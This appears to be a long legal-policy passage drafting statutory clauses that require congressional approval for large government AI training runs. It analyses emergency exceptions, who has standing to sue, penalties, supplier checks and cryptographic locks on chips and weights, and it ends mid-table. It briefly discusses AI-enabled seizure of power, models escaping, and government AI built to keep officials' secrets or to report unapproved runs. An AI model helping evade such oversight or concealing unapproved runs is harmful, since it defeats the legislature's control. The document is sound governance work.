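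The argument for an emergency exception is stronger for a model already in use. If a model dispatches ambulances, switching it off when its approval expires could kill people. The War Powers Resolution allows 30 extra days to withdraw troops safely. The statute could likewise allow 30 days to replace the model, during which it could not be given new users or tasks.

### A narrow exception

The draft below combines contingency permissions with short limits. It would follow subsection (g) of the model clause.

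> (h) *Emergencies.* (1) While an attack on computer systems is interrupting essential services in the United States, the president may permit a tested model to repair the affected systems, with their owners' consent, for up to seven days. (2) If the president has sent Congress a complete request to train and certifies that a foreign system makes waiting dangerous, the laboratory may begin the run. It shall stop after 30 days or 2×10²⁶ operations, whichever comes first. The president may use this paragraph once in each two-year Congress. (3) If ending an approved use at once would endanger life, the use may continue for up to 30 days while staff replace the model. (4) Under this subsection, nobody may copy the weights to another site, attack another system or train another model on the outputs. (5) Within 24 hours, the president shall send the responsible committees and Congress's research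 office the reasons, the evidence, and the numbers of chips and users. The independent testers shall send them the machine's logs every day. (6) Permission ends at the limit unless a joint resolution extends it. When permission ends, staff shall stop the run or use and seal the weights. Time spent paused counts toward the limit, and a new report does not restart it. (7) If a court holds any limit in this subsection invalid, the permission subject to that limit also ends.

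The two limits in (2) are nearly equal for the laboratory, whose machine would reach 2×10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A machine ten times as large would do so in under three days, so a limit in days alone would soon be too loose. The once-per-Congress rule is meant to keep the laboratory from starting every run under the exception and asking for approval afterwards.

The daily logs in (5) matter because the president's report may be incomplete or late. In May 2026, the administration's first announcement of its emergency arms sales covered only a third of their value. Logs would also show whether the model was still running after officials said it had stopped.

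The War Powers Resolution suspends its deadline if an armed attack prevents Congress from meeting. The draft leaves out this suspension because a president using AI to seize power could extend his own permission by keeping Congress from meeting.

A narrow list will omit some powers the president needs, because Congress will fail to foresee some emergencies. If the president needed to take an unlisted action within hours, he would have to wait for a vote or break the law, perhaps claiming a constitutional power to act anyway. Congress could reduce the risk by reviewing the list every year. It could also pass a law within days, but that would be too slow for an attack that ended within hours. A general waiver would cover such an attack, but it would also let a president bypass Congress whenever he chose to call something an emergency.

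## Who could sue to enforce the requirement

If the laboratory began its 100-day run without approval, or continued after an emergency permission had lapsed, someone would have to sue to stop it. A federal court would hear the case only if the plaintiff had standing, which means a concrete injury of its own that the court can remedy. An unapproved training run injures hardly anyone in a way that courts recognise, so the choice of plaintiff could decide the case before a judge considered the statute.

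### What a plaintiff has to prove

Standing has three elements. The plaintiff must have a real injury that affects the plaintiff in particular and has happened or is about to happen, the defendant must have caused that injury, and a court order must be likely to repair it. Judges decide standing before the claim itself, and in doing so they assume that the plaintiff is right about the law. The plaintiff also needs a cause of action, a legal rule that entitles this kind of plaintiff to bring this kind of claim.

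A case from this summer involved a law much like an approval requirement. Federal law bars new buildings on federal parkland in Washington "without express authority of Congress", but President Trump replaced the East Wing of the White House with a ballroom project paid for by private donors. A preservation group sued on behalf of a member, an architectural historian who visits the area about once a month and expected to dislike the view. In *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), five Supreme Court justices let construction continue because distaste is probably not the kind of injury that lets someone sue. They did not decide whether the ballroom was legal, though the four dissenters thought it probably was not. A critic in Lawfare objected that refusing to decide had the same effect as ruling for the president.

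A suit by a citizen who merely objected to the laboratory's training run would also fail. A suit based on fear that the model might escape and do harm would probably fail too, because nobody could show that the harm was imminent.

### Individual members of Congress

Individual members of Congress probably could not sue over a training run they never got to vote on, because courts usually treat that injury as belonging to Congress as a whole. The main exception is Coleman v. Miller (1939). Kansas's 40 state senators had split evenly over ratifying a constitutional amendment on child labour, and the lieutenant governor broke the tie in favour. The 20 opponents could sue because, if he had no right to vote, their votes had defeated ratification and officials had given those votes no effect.

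The Supreme Court kept that exception narrow in Raines v. Byrd (1997). Six members challenged a law that let the president cancel individual spending items after signing a bill. The law expressly allowed any member to sue, but the Court held that they lacked standing because their claimed loss of power was abstract and shared by all of Congress. A year later, plaintiffs who stood to lose money, including New York City, challenged the same law and won.

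Campbell v. Clinton (2000) is the closest parallel to a training run that Congress has refused to approve. In 1999 the House tied 213 to 213 on authorising air strikes against Yugoslavia. The measure failed, but the strikes continued, and thirty-one members sued. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most disputes between Congress and the president, ruled against them. It held that their votes had not been nullified, since Congress could still cut off the money or impeach. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Participation in Litigation* describes a 1999 case that members also lost, in which they complained that an executive order had denied them any chance to vote.

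In a later case, 215 members sued Trump under the constitutional clause that forbids officials to accept benefits from foreign governments without Congress's consent. A trial judge agreed in 2018 that he had deprived them of a vote, but the D.C. Circuit (2020) dismissed the suit. The members were not a majority of either chamber, so they could not have given or refused consent themselves. A group of 218 representatives who had already voted down the laboratory's request would have a better argument, because they would be in a similar position to the Kansas senators. But that majority could have the House sue in its own name, which is safer.

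Individual members may have more success enforcing a right that belongs to each of them. A condition in the homeland security funding law lets members visit immigration detention centres without notice, but immigration officials demanded seven days' notice and turned members away, according to the D.C. Circuit (2026). The members sued, and Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court enjoins ICE obstruction of Congressional visits* reports that the trial court found a "substantial likelihood of standing". On 8 May 2026 three appeals judges refused to suspend the trial court's order, which favoured the members. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the judges issued no majority opinion and that one of them, Neomi Rao, thought the members had no standing.

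An AI statute could similarly give every member a right to visit the laboratory and read the testers' results. If guards turned a member away, they would be denying that member a personal right. A court might order the laboratory to let the member in, but it would not stop the training run because of the denial.

### A whole chamber

A legislature that sues as an institution has a better chance than its individual members do. In Arizona State Legislature v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission (2015), voters had given a commission the power to draw electoral districts. The Supreme Court let the legislature challenge the change because it had lost a power of its own and both chambers had voted to sue. The Court said in a footnote that a suit by Congress against the president might be different. Four years later, in Virginia House of Delegates v. Bethune-Hill, it held that one chamber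 could not sue over a power that belonged to both.

The House of Representatives has twice got around this problem by suing over money. In House v. Burwell, a trial judge let it challenge health insurance payments that it argued Congress had not funded, but dismissed its other claim, that officials had carried out the health law incorrectly. Dayton and Newland (2021), in *Enforcement Provisions in New National Security Reforms Packages*, treat the case as one of several that support suits by an authorised chamber.

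In *United States House of Representatives v. Mnuchin* (2020), the D.C. Circuit drew the same line over Trump's border wall. Congress had provided $1.375 billion for barriers, and the House claimed that the administration was trying to spend $8.1 billion. Under the Constitution, no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation, and both chambers must pass an appropriation. The court compared this requirement to a lock with two keys and held that the executive had "snatched the House's key out of its hands", an injury that belonged to the House alone. But it dismissed the claim that officials had exceeded their powers under a statute, because once a law has passed, breaking it does not specially injure the chamber that voted for it.

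Because of this distinction, a House that argued only that the laboratory's run violated the ban would probably lose on standing. It should argue instead that the Energy Department was spending money that the House had refused to provide. The spending ban in subsection (b) and the rule about funding laws in (f) would therefore help the House establish standing more than the main prohibition would. The Justice Department would answer that the dispute was still about a statute, and it could cite Dalton v. Specter (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that an official who exceeds statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution.

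The House's argument about money would be weaker if companies donated the computation for the run, though the House could still point to staff salaries and electricity. Donors are paying for the ballroom, and companies have already promised computing credits to the Genesis Mission. The detention case shows how officials might exploit this weakness. After losing in court, the homeland security department reissued its policy and said that money outside the annual funding law would pay for it. The next ruling relied partly on evidence that annual funds had paid for the policy after all, according to Roll Call's *Judge again blocks DHS policy on lawmaker detention center visits* (2026). Congress should word its spending ban to cover every source of money, including gifts.

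The border wall ruling is also no longer binding. The Supreme Court vacated it in October 2021, after President Biden had stopped construction and the case had become moot, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court ends legal clash over border wall spending* (2021). Biden's Justice Department had asked for this in *Yellen v. House* (2021), so presidents of both parties have resisted such suits. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Why the D.C. Circuit Likely Was Incorrect* argued that Bethune-Hill probably ruled out the House's claim, even though its writer agreed with the House about the wall. The objection is serious because Congress as a whole appropriates money. The best reply is that a single chamber can refuse an appropriation but cannot draw electoral districts alone.

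A chamber can also sue for information. In 2019 a House committee ordered Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House lawyer, to testify, and Trump told him not to. In *Committee on the Judiciary v. McGahn* (2020), the D.C. Circuit held that withholding testimony to which the House was entitled was a concrete injury. Three weeks later a smaller panel of the court dismissed the suit because no statute authorised the House to bring it (Setzer 2020, *D.C. Circuit Panel Rules Against House in McGahn Case*). The full court later threw out that second ruling and ended the case (Wright, Rybicki and Iheanacho 2021, *House Subpoena Power Wins*). By then McGahn had testified under an agreement, two years after the committee's order, and in that time the laboratory could finish seven 100-day runs.

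Some scholars argue that Congress can never sue the executive. *Standing, Politics, and Exhaustion* summarises Tara Grove's argument that Article I gives Congress no power to sue, and John Harrison's that the Constitution's division of powers rules such suits out. Nash, in *A Functional Theory of Congressional Standing*, would instead ask whether the executive had interfered with one of Congress's functions, such as gathering information or voting. An unapproved training run would interfere with both. Neumeister, in *Reviving the Power of the Purse*, thinks suits over appropriations could restore some of Congress's influence over national security. The Supreme Court has never settled whether Congress can sue the executive.

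### Companies, employees and the public

A company that the government forced to take part would have the clearest private injury. If officials used the Defense Production Act to order it to train the model, it would lose chips, staff time and sales. Steel companies sued after President Truman seized their mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 55 days after the seizure. But in the running example the government uses its own machine, and a willing contractor has little reason to sue a paying customer.

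A rival developer might sue after deployment. If the Pentagon replaced a company's model with the laboratory's, the company would lose revenue, and courts have long accepted harm from unlawful competition as an injury. During training, the company would need a more immediate injury, such as losing a shipment of chips that officials had diverted to the laboratory. But many developers would hesitate to sue a government that buys their products and regulates them.

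An engineer whose manager orders her to start an illegal run faces a dilemma but has a weak case. In 2016 an army captain, Nathan Smith, argued that fighting the Islamic State without Congress's approval forced him to break his oath. A trial judge held that he had no standing, partly because obeying the order would not have exposed him to punishment. An appeals court later dismissed the case as moot. An engineer who refused and lost her job would have an injury, but she would normally have to bring her claim to an employment board, and winning would restore her job without stopping the run. If the statute punished staff who took part in an illegal run, an engineer ordered to start one could argue that she faced punishment whether she obeyed or refused.

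The main obstacle for people whom the model might investigate is Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they often spoke to foreigners whom the government was likely to monitor. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they had no standing because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their calls or certainly would. Almost nobody could have proved this, since the program was secret. The Court also held that they could not create an injury by spending money on precautions against surveillance.

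The same would be true if an intelligence agency used the laboratory's model to choose whom to investigate. Targets would not know, and judges would dismiss their suspicions as speculation. A defendant who learned that the government had used the model to build its case against him would have standing, but he might never find out. In Clapper the government assured the justices that prosecutors told defendants when they used the surveillance at issue, but it later emerged that they had not. An AI statute should require prosecutors to disclose any use of the model.

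Residents near the laboratory might have a stronger claim to standing than any of these people. In Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group (1978), people living near planned nuclear plants could challenge a law limiting the plants' liability, because the plants would heat nearby lakes and release some radiation. Their injury did not have to be connected to their legal argument. If gas turbines powered the laboratory's chips, a neighbour who breathed the fumes could argue that the illegal training run was causing them. The ballroom decision did not rule this out, since the majority distinguished pollution from mere offence. But the neighbour would have to show that the turbines would run less if the training stopped, and the laboratory could use its chips for other work instead.

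### The Comptroller General

Congress could also let an official sue. If a president refuses to spend money that Congress has provided, the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 authorises the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to sue for its release. A similar clause could let the Comptroller General sue to stop spending on an unapproved run.

Columbia Law School's *Appropriated, but Unobligated* counts one such lawsuit in half a century, filed in 1975, and it became moot when officials released the funds. In 2025 a GAO spokesperson called a lawsuit a "last resort", according to MeriTalk's *GAO flags ICA violations, remains undecided on lawsuits*. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, urged GAO to sue after it had found seven violations (Raw Story's *GOP senator pushes back on pro-Trump Supreme Court ruling*). The 1974 Act also requires the Comptroller General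 to explain the case to Congress and then wait 25 days, not counting long recesses, before suing, and a quarter of the laboratory's run would be over by then.

The constitutional doubts are more serious. In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court held that officials whom Congress appoints may not bring lawsuits to enforce the law, because that is the executive's job. The president appoints the Comptroller General, but Congress can remove him, and in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) the Court held that this removal power barred him from executive tasks. The laboratory's lawyers would cite both cases to challenge his authority to sue.

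Giving the Comptroller General power to sue might even prevent others from suing. In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that only the GAO could sue over withheld foreign aid, according to Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025). The panel narrowed its opinion later that month. In September, however, the Supreme Court let Trump withhold about $4 billion, partly because the 1974 Act probably barred the aid groups' suit, even though a sentence in the Act preserves other people's claims in such cases. Freking (2026), in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, notes that the president's authority over foreign affairs was also a major factor in the Court's decision.

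Trump repeated the manoeuvre with domestic spending in September 2026, five days before the end of the financial year. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reports that the GAO again called it illegal. Any lawsuit over those cuts would show whether private plaintiffs do better when foreign affairs are not involved. The laboratory's opponents would be in a weaker position than the aid groups in one respect, because nobody loses grant money when the government spends too much on computing. Spending decisions often have no clearly injured party, according to Brookings' *GAO's role in appropriations oversight*.

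### What Congress can write into the law

Congress cannot give someone standing just by declaring that they have it. The members in Raines had a statute that let them sue, but the Supreme Court still held that they lacked standing. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), 8,185 people sued a credit agency that had wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists. The Court allowed damages for the false flag only to the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses. For the rest, the agency had violated a statute but caused no real harm. Congress can, however, create rights to things that people can lose, such as information or access to a building.

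A statute can also supply everything a lawsuit needs except the injury. A 2021 House bill on war powers, analysed by Dayton and Newland, would have let either chamber vote to sue any executive official, including the president. Three judges would have heard the case within 30 days, and any appeal would have gone straight to the Supreme Court. The express right to sue matters because the general law on challenging agency actions does not cover the president.

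Dayton and Newland would change two details. They prefer to draw the three judges' names at random rather than have the chief judge of the D.C. Circuit choose them. They also suggest letting the member who wrote the resolution take over the lawsuit, because each chamber's lawyers work in effect for its leader. In 2019 and 2020, the Senate passed two resolutions against Trump's military policies over the opposition of its majority leader, Mitch McConnell, whose own appointee would have handled any resulting case.

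The full chamber should vote on whether to sue. The House has often let a five-member leadership group authorise lawsuits, sometimes by three votes to two, and the executive has argued that the group's approval is not enough. A guaranteed vote would matter most in the Senate, where 41 senators could otherwise filibuster a decision to sue.

The following subsection would come after the emergency exception in the model clause.

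> (i) *Lawsuits.* (1) Either chamber may sue any officer, agency or contractor to stop a covered act that lacks approval, or to obtain information that this section requires. The chamber shall first authorize the suit by majority vote, and any member may force that vote within three days. (2) Anyone injured by an unapproved covered act may also sue. (3) Three judges, drawn by lot, shall rule within 14 days. Any appeal goes directly to the Supreme Court. (4) The judges may examine secret evidence in private, despite the state secrets privilege. The independent testers' signed count of operations is evidence of the amount of training. (5) Keeping or using the weights from an unapproved run is itself a covered act, and the court may order staff to seal them. (6) No right to sue under this subsection excludes any other.

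### Secret evidence and political questions

The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The head of the department must claim it formally, and a judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger of that harm. In United States v. Reynolds (1953), the widows of three civilians who had died in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without any judge reading it. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment on board.

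The state secrets privilege can end a case if the secret evidence is central to it. Subsection (i)(4) is therefore meant to reduce the case to how many operations the laboratory has performed and whether Congress has approved them, which is public. The statute should also name the privilege. In FBI v. Fazaga (2022), the Supreme Court held that a procedure for judges to review surveillance secretly did not displace the privilege, partly because Congress had never mentioned it. Presidents would reply that the privilege comes from the Constitution and that Congress cannot remove it, which no court has settled.

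A more basic problem arises if the whole run is secret, because a chamber cannot sue over a run it does not know about. A chamber that relies on rumours would face the same objection as the plaintiffs in Clapper, that its claimed injury is too speculative.

Courts also decline to decide "political questions", which the Constitution leaves to the other branches or which no legal standard can answer. In Campbell, one judge thought courts had no workable test for whether a war had begun. Courts could judge a count of operations much more easily than "hostilities". In Zivotofsky v. Clinton (2012), the Supreme Court held that judges may decide whether a statute is valid even when it concerns foreign policy. But when senators challenged President Carter's withdrawal from a treaty with Taiwan in 1979, Justice Lewis Powell thought the courts should wait until Congress had taken a position. A formal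 vote to sue over the laboratory would meet that objection.

### A ruling that comes too late

The ballroom case shows how slowly even an urgent lawsuit can move. On 5 March 2026, the preservation group asked for an order to stop construction, and it got one 26 days later. An appeals court suspended the order 17 days after that and upheld it on 7 August, but the Supreme Court suspended it again on 31 August. A training run that began on the day of the request would have finished on 13 June, eight weeks before the appeals court ruled.

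With the deadlines in subsection (i), the House could vote on day 4 and have a ruling by day 18, when the laboratory would have performed about 1.2×10²⁶ operations. Under the 30-day limit of the 2021 bill, the ruling might come on day 34, after nearly twice as many operations. The Supreme Court could still suspend either ruling while it considered an appeal, and Congress would be unwise to count on the Court meeting a deadline.

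Before a full trial, judges weigh the harm that an order would do against the harm of waiting. In the ballroom case, the heads of the CIA and FBI, among others, warned of risks to national security, and the majority gave their statements great weight. The same officials would surely warn that stopping the laboratory would help a rival. The House would have a good answer, because a training run is easier to pause than construction on a half-finished building. Staff can save the model's weights and resume later, so two weeks with the chips idle would cost about $100 million and damage nothing.

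If the training run finished before the court ruled, the government would argue that the case was moot. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit threw out an order against a freeze on federal grants because the White House budget office had withdrawn the memo that called for the freeze, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*. Subsection (i)(5) is meant to prevent the laboratory's case from becoming moot by making it illegal to keep the finished weights. A judge could then order staff to seal them.

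### The plaintiffs ranked

The court decisions of 2025 and 2026 have hurt private plaintiffs most. They have slightly helped individual members of Congress, but only in suits over personal rights, and the prospects for a suit by a whole chamber are about the same as in 2021. The elections changed more than the courts did, because from January Democrats will have enough votes in the House to authorise a suit. In the Senate, their 56 seats would be enough only if the statute guaranteed a vote.

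This ranking assumes that subsection (i) is law and that the laboratory trains on its own machine without approval.

| Rank | Plaintiff | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both chambers together | They jointly hold the power that the president bypassed, so the objection from Bethune-Hill disappears. |
| 2 | One chamber, over money | The D.C. Circuit accepted this injury in 2020, but its ruling no longer binds anyone. |
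| 3 | A company that loses chips or sales | The injury is clear, but it may not arise until deployment, and the company may not want to sue. |
| 4 | A neighbour whom the power supply harms | Pollution is a recognised injury, but stopping the run might not reduce it. |
| 5 | A person against whom officials use the model | The injury is strong once known, but it comes after training and may stay secret. |
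| 6 | The Comptroller General | The office has the expertise, but the Constitution probably bars the suit. |
| 7 | An employee who refuses to take part | A court or board might restore the job, but probably would not stop the run. |
| 8 | Individual members of Congress | Raines and Campbell stand in the way, except where a member enforces a personal right. |
| 9 | A concerned citizen | The ballroom decision rules out a suit based on disagreement alone. |

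## Enforcement without a lawsuit

A court might refuse to hear a case about the laboratory's training run, or might rule too late. But the laboratory can't train a model without money, engineers, chips and electricity, and Congress could punish the people who supply them for an unapproved run. A determined president can protect those people by telling the Justice Department not to prosecute them, pardoning them, firing officials who object, and obtaining an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel that the run is legal.

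### The Antideficiency Act

Officials who spend or commit money that Congress has not made available already risk prison under the Antideficiency Act, at least on paper. Congress passed the Act, a group of laws dating from 1870, because agencies kept spending a year's money too early and then asking for more. According to the Congressional Research Service, an official who breaks the Act can be suspended or dismissed, and one who does so wilfully can face a fine and up to two years in prison. Agencies must report every violation to the president and Congress, including those that GAO finds.

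Nobody has ever received a criminal penalty under the Act, according to Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025). In an older primer, the American Action Forum, a think tank, found that agencies had suspended or removed only eight employees under it since 2005.

Most recorded violations of the Antideficiency Act are mistakes. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) describes how the Army National Guard overspent its bonus money by $102 million and its director then verbally counselled the official responsible. In the case most like an unapproved training run, Agriculture Department staff bought $2.6 million of vehicle tracking equipment without the written approval required by statute. The department took more than three years to report this, and by then the responsible officer had left.

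The Act is weakest when the president gives the order. During the shutdown of October 2025, Trump had the Pentagon pay troops from research and other funds, and his administration maintained that this was legal. David Super, a law professor, told Roll Call that both of the Act's remedies depend on agencies that the White House controls. A later administration can bring charges within five years of a violation, but Biden's brought none over the violations that GAO found in the shutdown of 2018–19. Super considers those violations less serious. In one, officials illegally recalled staff to county farm offices, and the Agriculture Department did not report it until about a year after the deadline for prosecution.

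The Justice Department has also broken the Act itself, according to GAO's *Application of the Antideficiency Act*, a ruling of 17 November 2026. Congress had provided emergency funds on condition that the president designate all of them as emergency spending. He designated only some, and the Justice Department, the housing department and NASA spent money anyway. An approval requirement is a similar condition on spending. The Energy Department may have violated the Act too. GAO told the department to report a violation if it had spent more than Congress provided for 2025, according to E&E News' *DOE spent money not appropriated by Congress*.

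The spending ban in (b) of the model clause might not trigger the Antideficiency Act. In a 2007 opinion about refreshments at environmental conferences, the Justice Department said that a ban triggers the Act only if it is in the law that provides the money. GAO thinks a ban in any statute is enough. Under the department's view, a breach of (b) by the laboratory would not violate the Act, because the ban is in a separate law. Congress should therefore state that a breach of (b) violates the Act, and repeat the ban in each year's funding laws.

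### Prosecution, pardons and immunity

Congress cannot make the Justice Department prosecute anyone. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) also makes it harder to give enforcement to someone more independent of the president. Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission without the cause that a statute required. Six justices upheld the firings because the commissioners exercised executive power and therefore had to answer to the president. They counted the decision whether to sue as part of that power, and held that it "may not be cleaved off from the Executive Branch".

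For most of the period from 1978 to 1999, judges could appoint an independent counsel to investigate senior officials, and the attorney general could remove the counsel only for good cause. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1988. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the *Slaughter* ruling did not settle whether Congress may still protect lower-ranking officers. The ruling may also affect job protections for civil servants. A new independent counsel law would therefore be legally risky.

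A president can pardon a federal crime before anyone brings charges, but only after someone has committed it, so an engineer starting an illegal training run would have to rely on a promise of a pardon. Companies can receive pardons too. In March 2025, Trump pardoned the company that owns the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. But a pardon does not cancel damages owed to private people or make an illegal contract valid.

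The president faces little risk of prosecution. In Trump v. United States (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a former president is immune from prosecution for using his core constitutional powers, and presumptively immune for other official acts. The Court counted his discussions with Justice Department officials among those core powers, so he could tell them to ignore the laboratory's run without risking prosecution. Ordering the run would probably count as an official act. Congress could impeach him, but conviction takes 67 senators. The immunity does not extend to the energy secretary, the engineers or the suppliers.

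### Penalties for officials and vendors

O'Keefe proposes civil and criminal penalties for officials and vendors who wilfully break his ban, in addition to the penalties in the Antideficiency Act. His proposed penalties cover only deployment, but Congress could extend them to training.

The word "wilfully" would make convictions harder, because an official who had read an OLC opinion could claim to have believed the run was legal. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said that his department would not prosecute interrogators who had relied on OLC's advice in good faith, even though the new administration had withdrawn that advice. Congress could instead punish anyone who "knowingly" took part. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that the official knew the size of the run and that Congress had not approved it.

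Congress could also allow an OLC opinion as a defence only if both chambers received it before the run began. A court might still excuse a junior engineer who followed official advice, since punishing her could violate due process. But the rule would give officials a strong reason to send Congress the opinion early.

### The Pentagon's equity stakes

Recent Pentagon investments show how long officials can act without explaining their legal authority. Press (2026) recounts in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* that the department bought 15% of the mining company MP Materials for $400 million in mid-2025. In January 2026 it announced a $1 billion investment in a missile business owned by L3Harris. The White House budget office had asked Congress for explicit authority to buy such stakes, but Congress left it out of the annual defence law.

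At a Senate hearing, the armed services committee's senior Democrat asked a Pentagon official for the legal basis. The official said the department's lawyers had worked on one. When the Republican chairman asked how long it would take to send it, the official gave no date.

Press thinks the Pentagon's equity purchases are probably illegal. The Pentagon has cited the Defense Production Act, but that law never mentions equity, and it requires Congress to authorise spending above $50 million unless the president waives the rule. Nobody has disclosed a waiver. The Pentagon has also cited its industrial base fund, but a December 2025 law lists the forms that payments from the fund may take, and equity is not among them. The best argument for the Pentagon is that Congress had voted billions of dollars for "investments" in the same industries.

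The companies had strong reasons to accept the money. L3Harris's share price rose 11% on the news, even though the company might have to unwind the deal if it is later found illegal. This is evidence against relying on suppliers to enforce a statute. But no law expressly banned the stakes or threatened the companies with penalties, and an approval requirement could do both. The Senate has since passed a defence bill that would permit limited stakes through a different office.

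### Watchdogs and whistleblowers

An inspector general investigates a department from the inside and reports to both Congress and the department's head. The Energy Department's inspector general could compare the laboratory's logs with the approved figure. But the president can fire inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later found the firings illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Temporary replacements can also stay past their legal time limit, as GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* reported of the Education Department in September 2026.

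Engineers would know about an illegal run before any auditor did, but they could go to prison for telling a reporter about a secret project, so they would need a safe way to tell Congress. Intelligence employees can report an "urgent concern" to their inspector general, and the agency's head must normally forward a credible complaint to the intelligence committees within seven days. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine after OLC advised that it was not an urgent concern. Congress received it 44 days after the employee filed it, which is enough time for the laboratory to perform three times as many operations as the training threshold allows.

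The AI statute should therefore let staff take classified evidence directly to the responsible committees or to Congress's research office, without anyone's permission. Protection against retaliation is harder to guarantee, because after Slaughter the president can probably fire the members of the employment board that would hear a dismissed engineer's claim.

GAO can work quickly when the facts are public. It ruled on Trump's cancellation of domestic spending in September 2026 within four days, according to Freking. But its ruling on the emergency funds came nearly 20 months after the president's message, and the housing department had still not answered its questions. GAO's findings do not bind the executive branch, but if it published a finding that the laboratory's run was illegal, suppliers and staff could no longer say they hadn't known.

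### What suppliers could check

Most suppliers expect to be in business long after a president leaves office, so they have reason to worry about the next administration. Congress could require them to check a public register for an approval before serving a covered run. The duty would have to depend on what each supplier can see.

A company that rents out cloud computing time knows how many chip-hours it sells. Even at full rated speed, the chips in the example need about 14 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. Any agency order larger than that should therefore carry an approval number. The laboratory could split its order among several companies, so each should also report large orders to the independent testers.

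A chipmaker may deliver chips a year before the laboratory requests approval, so the chipmaker can report the sale but cannot check for approval. A power company has even less information, because the machine would draw 150 megawatts, at an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, whether it was training a model or forecasting the weather. The power company's duty should begin only when the testers notify it of an illegal run. Even then, the energy secretary might use emergency powers over electricity to order it to keep supplying the laboratory.

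Congress has tried supplier duties before, against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. From 19 January 2025, a law exposed app stores and hosting companies to fines of $5,000 per American user, or about $850 billion for 170 million users. Apple and Google removed the app. Trump promised not to enforce the law, and TikTok was running again within a day. Apple and Google restored it to their stores in mid-February, after the attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not be liable. The fines were large enough that the companies wanted written assurance, but that assurance was enough for them to offer the app again.

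An AI statute should make such a letter worthless by forbidding officials to waive penalties or release claims. It should also void contracts for an unapproved run, so that a later administration could recover the $720 million paid for the computation. Finally, it should extend the usual five-year limit on prosecution, which would expire before the next president took office if the run took place in the first three years of a two-term presidency.

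The Defense Production Act protects companies from liability for obeying orders under it, even if a court later finds the orders invalid. The veto statute should exclude that protection by name. The government also now owns part of the chipmaker Intel, and a company may find it harder to refuse a request from one of its own shareholders.

### Career staff and automation

Career engineers are in a similar position to suppliers. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that the law protects staff who refuse to break it, and that those who obey illegal orders may face charges under a later president. Even a small chance of prosecution can worry someone with a pension and a mortgage. The American Action Forum quotes an IRS employee who testified that, because the Antideficiency Act carries criminal penalties, "we take it very seriously".

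The number of people also matters. Suppose the laboratory needs 200 people for the run, and each has a 2% chance of refusing to take part or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 98%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people remain, the chance falls to 18%. In practice people influence each other, and a president could pick ten loyal employees more easily than 200, so the actual drop could be larger.

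The threat of prison can deter staff, but not the AI systems that would replace them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, developers will build government AI to obey its superiors and keep their secrets. Liability therefore works best before AI replaces most of the staff, which is a further reason to require approval for the training run as well as deployment.

Congress could slow the loss of this check by requiring named people at the laboratory, the cloud company and the testing office to sign a statement that the run has approval. It could also require the AI systems that operate the machine to report unapproved runs to Congress, which O'Keefe and colleagues list as a topic for research. But staff who can retrain those systems could stop them from reporting.

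The following subsection would come after the one on lawsuits.

> (j) *Penalties and suppliers.* (1) Anyone who knowingly carries out, pays for or supplies an unapproved covered act commits a crime and owes a civil penalty. A breach of (b) also violates the Antideficiency Act. (2) The government may bring charges or recover payments for ten years. (3) A supplier shall check the public register before selling an agency more than 14 million chip-hours for one project, and shall report large sales of chips or computing time to the independent testers. (4) A contract to supply an unapproved covered act is void. No official may waive a penalty or release a claim under this section. (5) A legal opinion from the executive branch is a defence only if both chambers received it before the act. (6) No order under the Defense Production Act or any other law excuses a breach. (7) No one may punish a person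 for refusing to take part or for giving evidence of a breach to the responsible committees or Congress's research office.

### Locks and keys

Technical locks could stop an unapproved run without anyone having to refuse an order. Once a joint resolution became law, the key holders would issue an electronic licence naming the machine, the maximum number of operations it could perform and the end date. They would sign the licence with a secret code, and the machine could verify the signature but not forge it. Control software on the chips would allow large-scale training only up to the limit. For deployment, staff would keep the weights encrypted, and the key holders would release the decryption key only to approved machines. Several people could share a key, using well-known mathematical methods that split a secret into, for example, five parts so that any three recover it but any two reveal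 nothing.

The training lock would be the weaker of the two, because the laboratory would own the machine. Engineers with enough time could probably replace the control software, and the president could order the chipmaker to supply a version without the lock. But more people would have to break the law knowingly, and they would probably leave evidence. Encryption protects finished weights better, if nobody made an unencrypted copy during training.

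*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends security that holds even against a project's senior executives, but acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards while taking power. Nuclear weapons are only a partial precedent. American warheads have had coded locks since the 1960s, but these prevent use without the president's authority, whereas a lock on an AGI laboratory would have to hold against the president's orders.

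The choice of key holder determines whether firing people can open the lock.

| Key holder | If the president wants an unapproved run | If Congress has approved the run |
|---|---|---|
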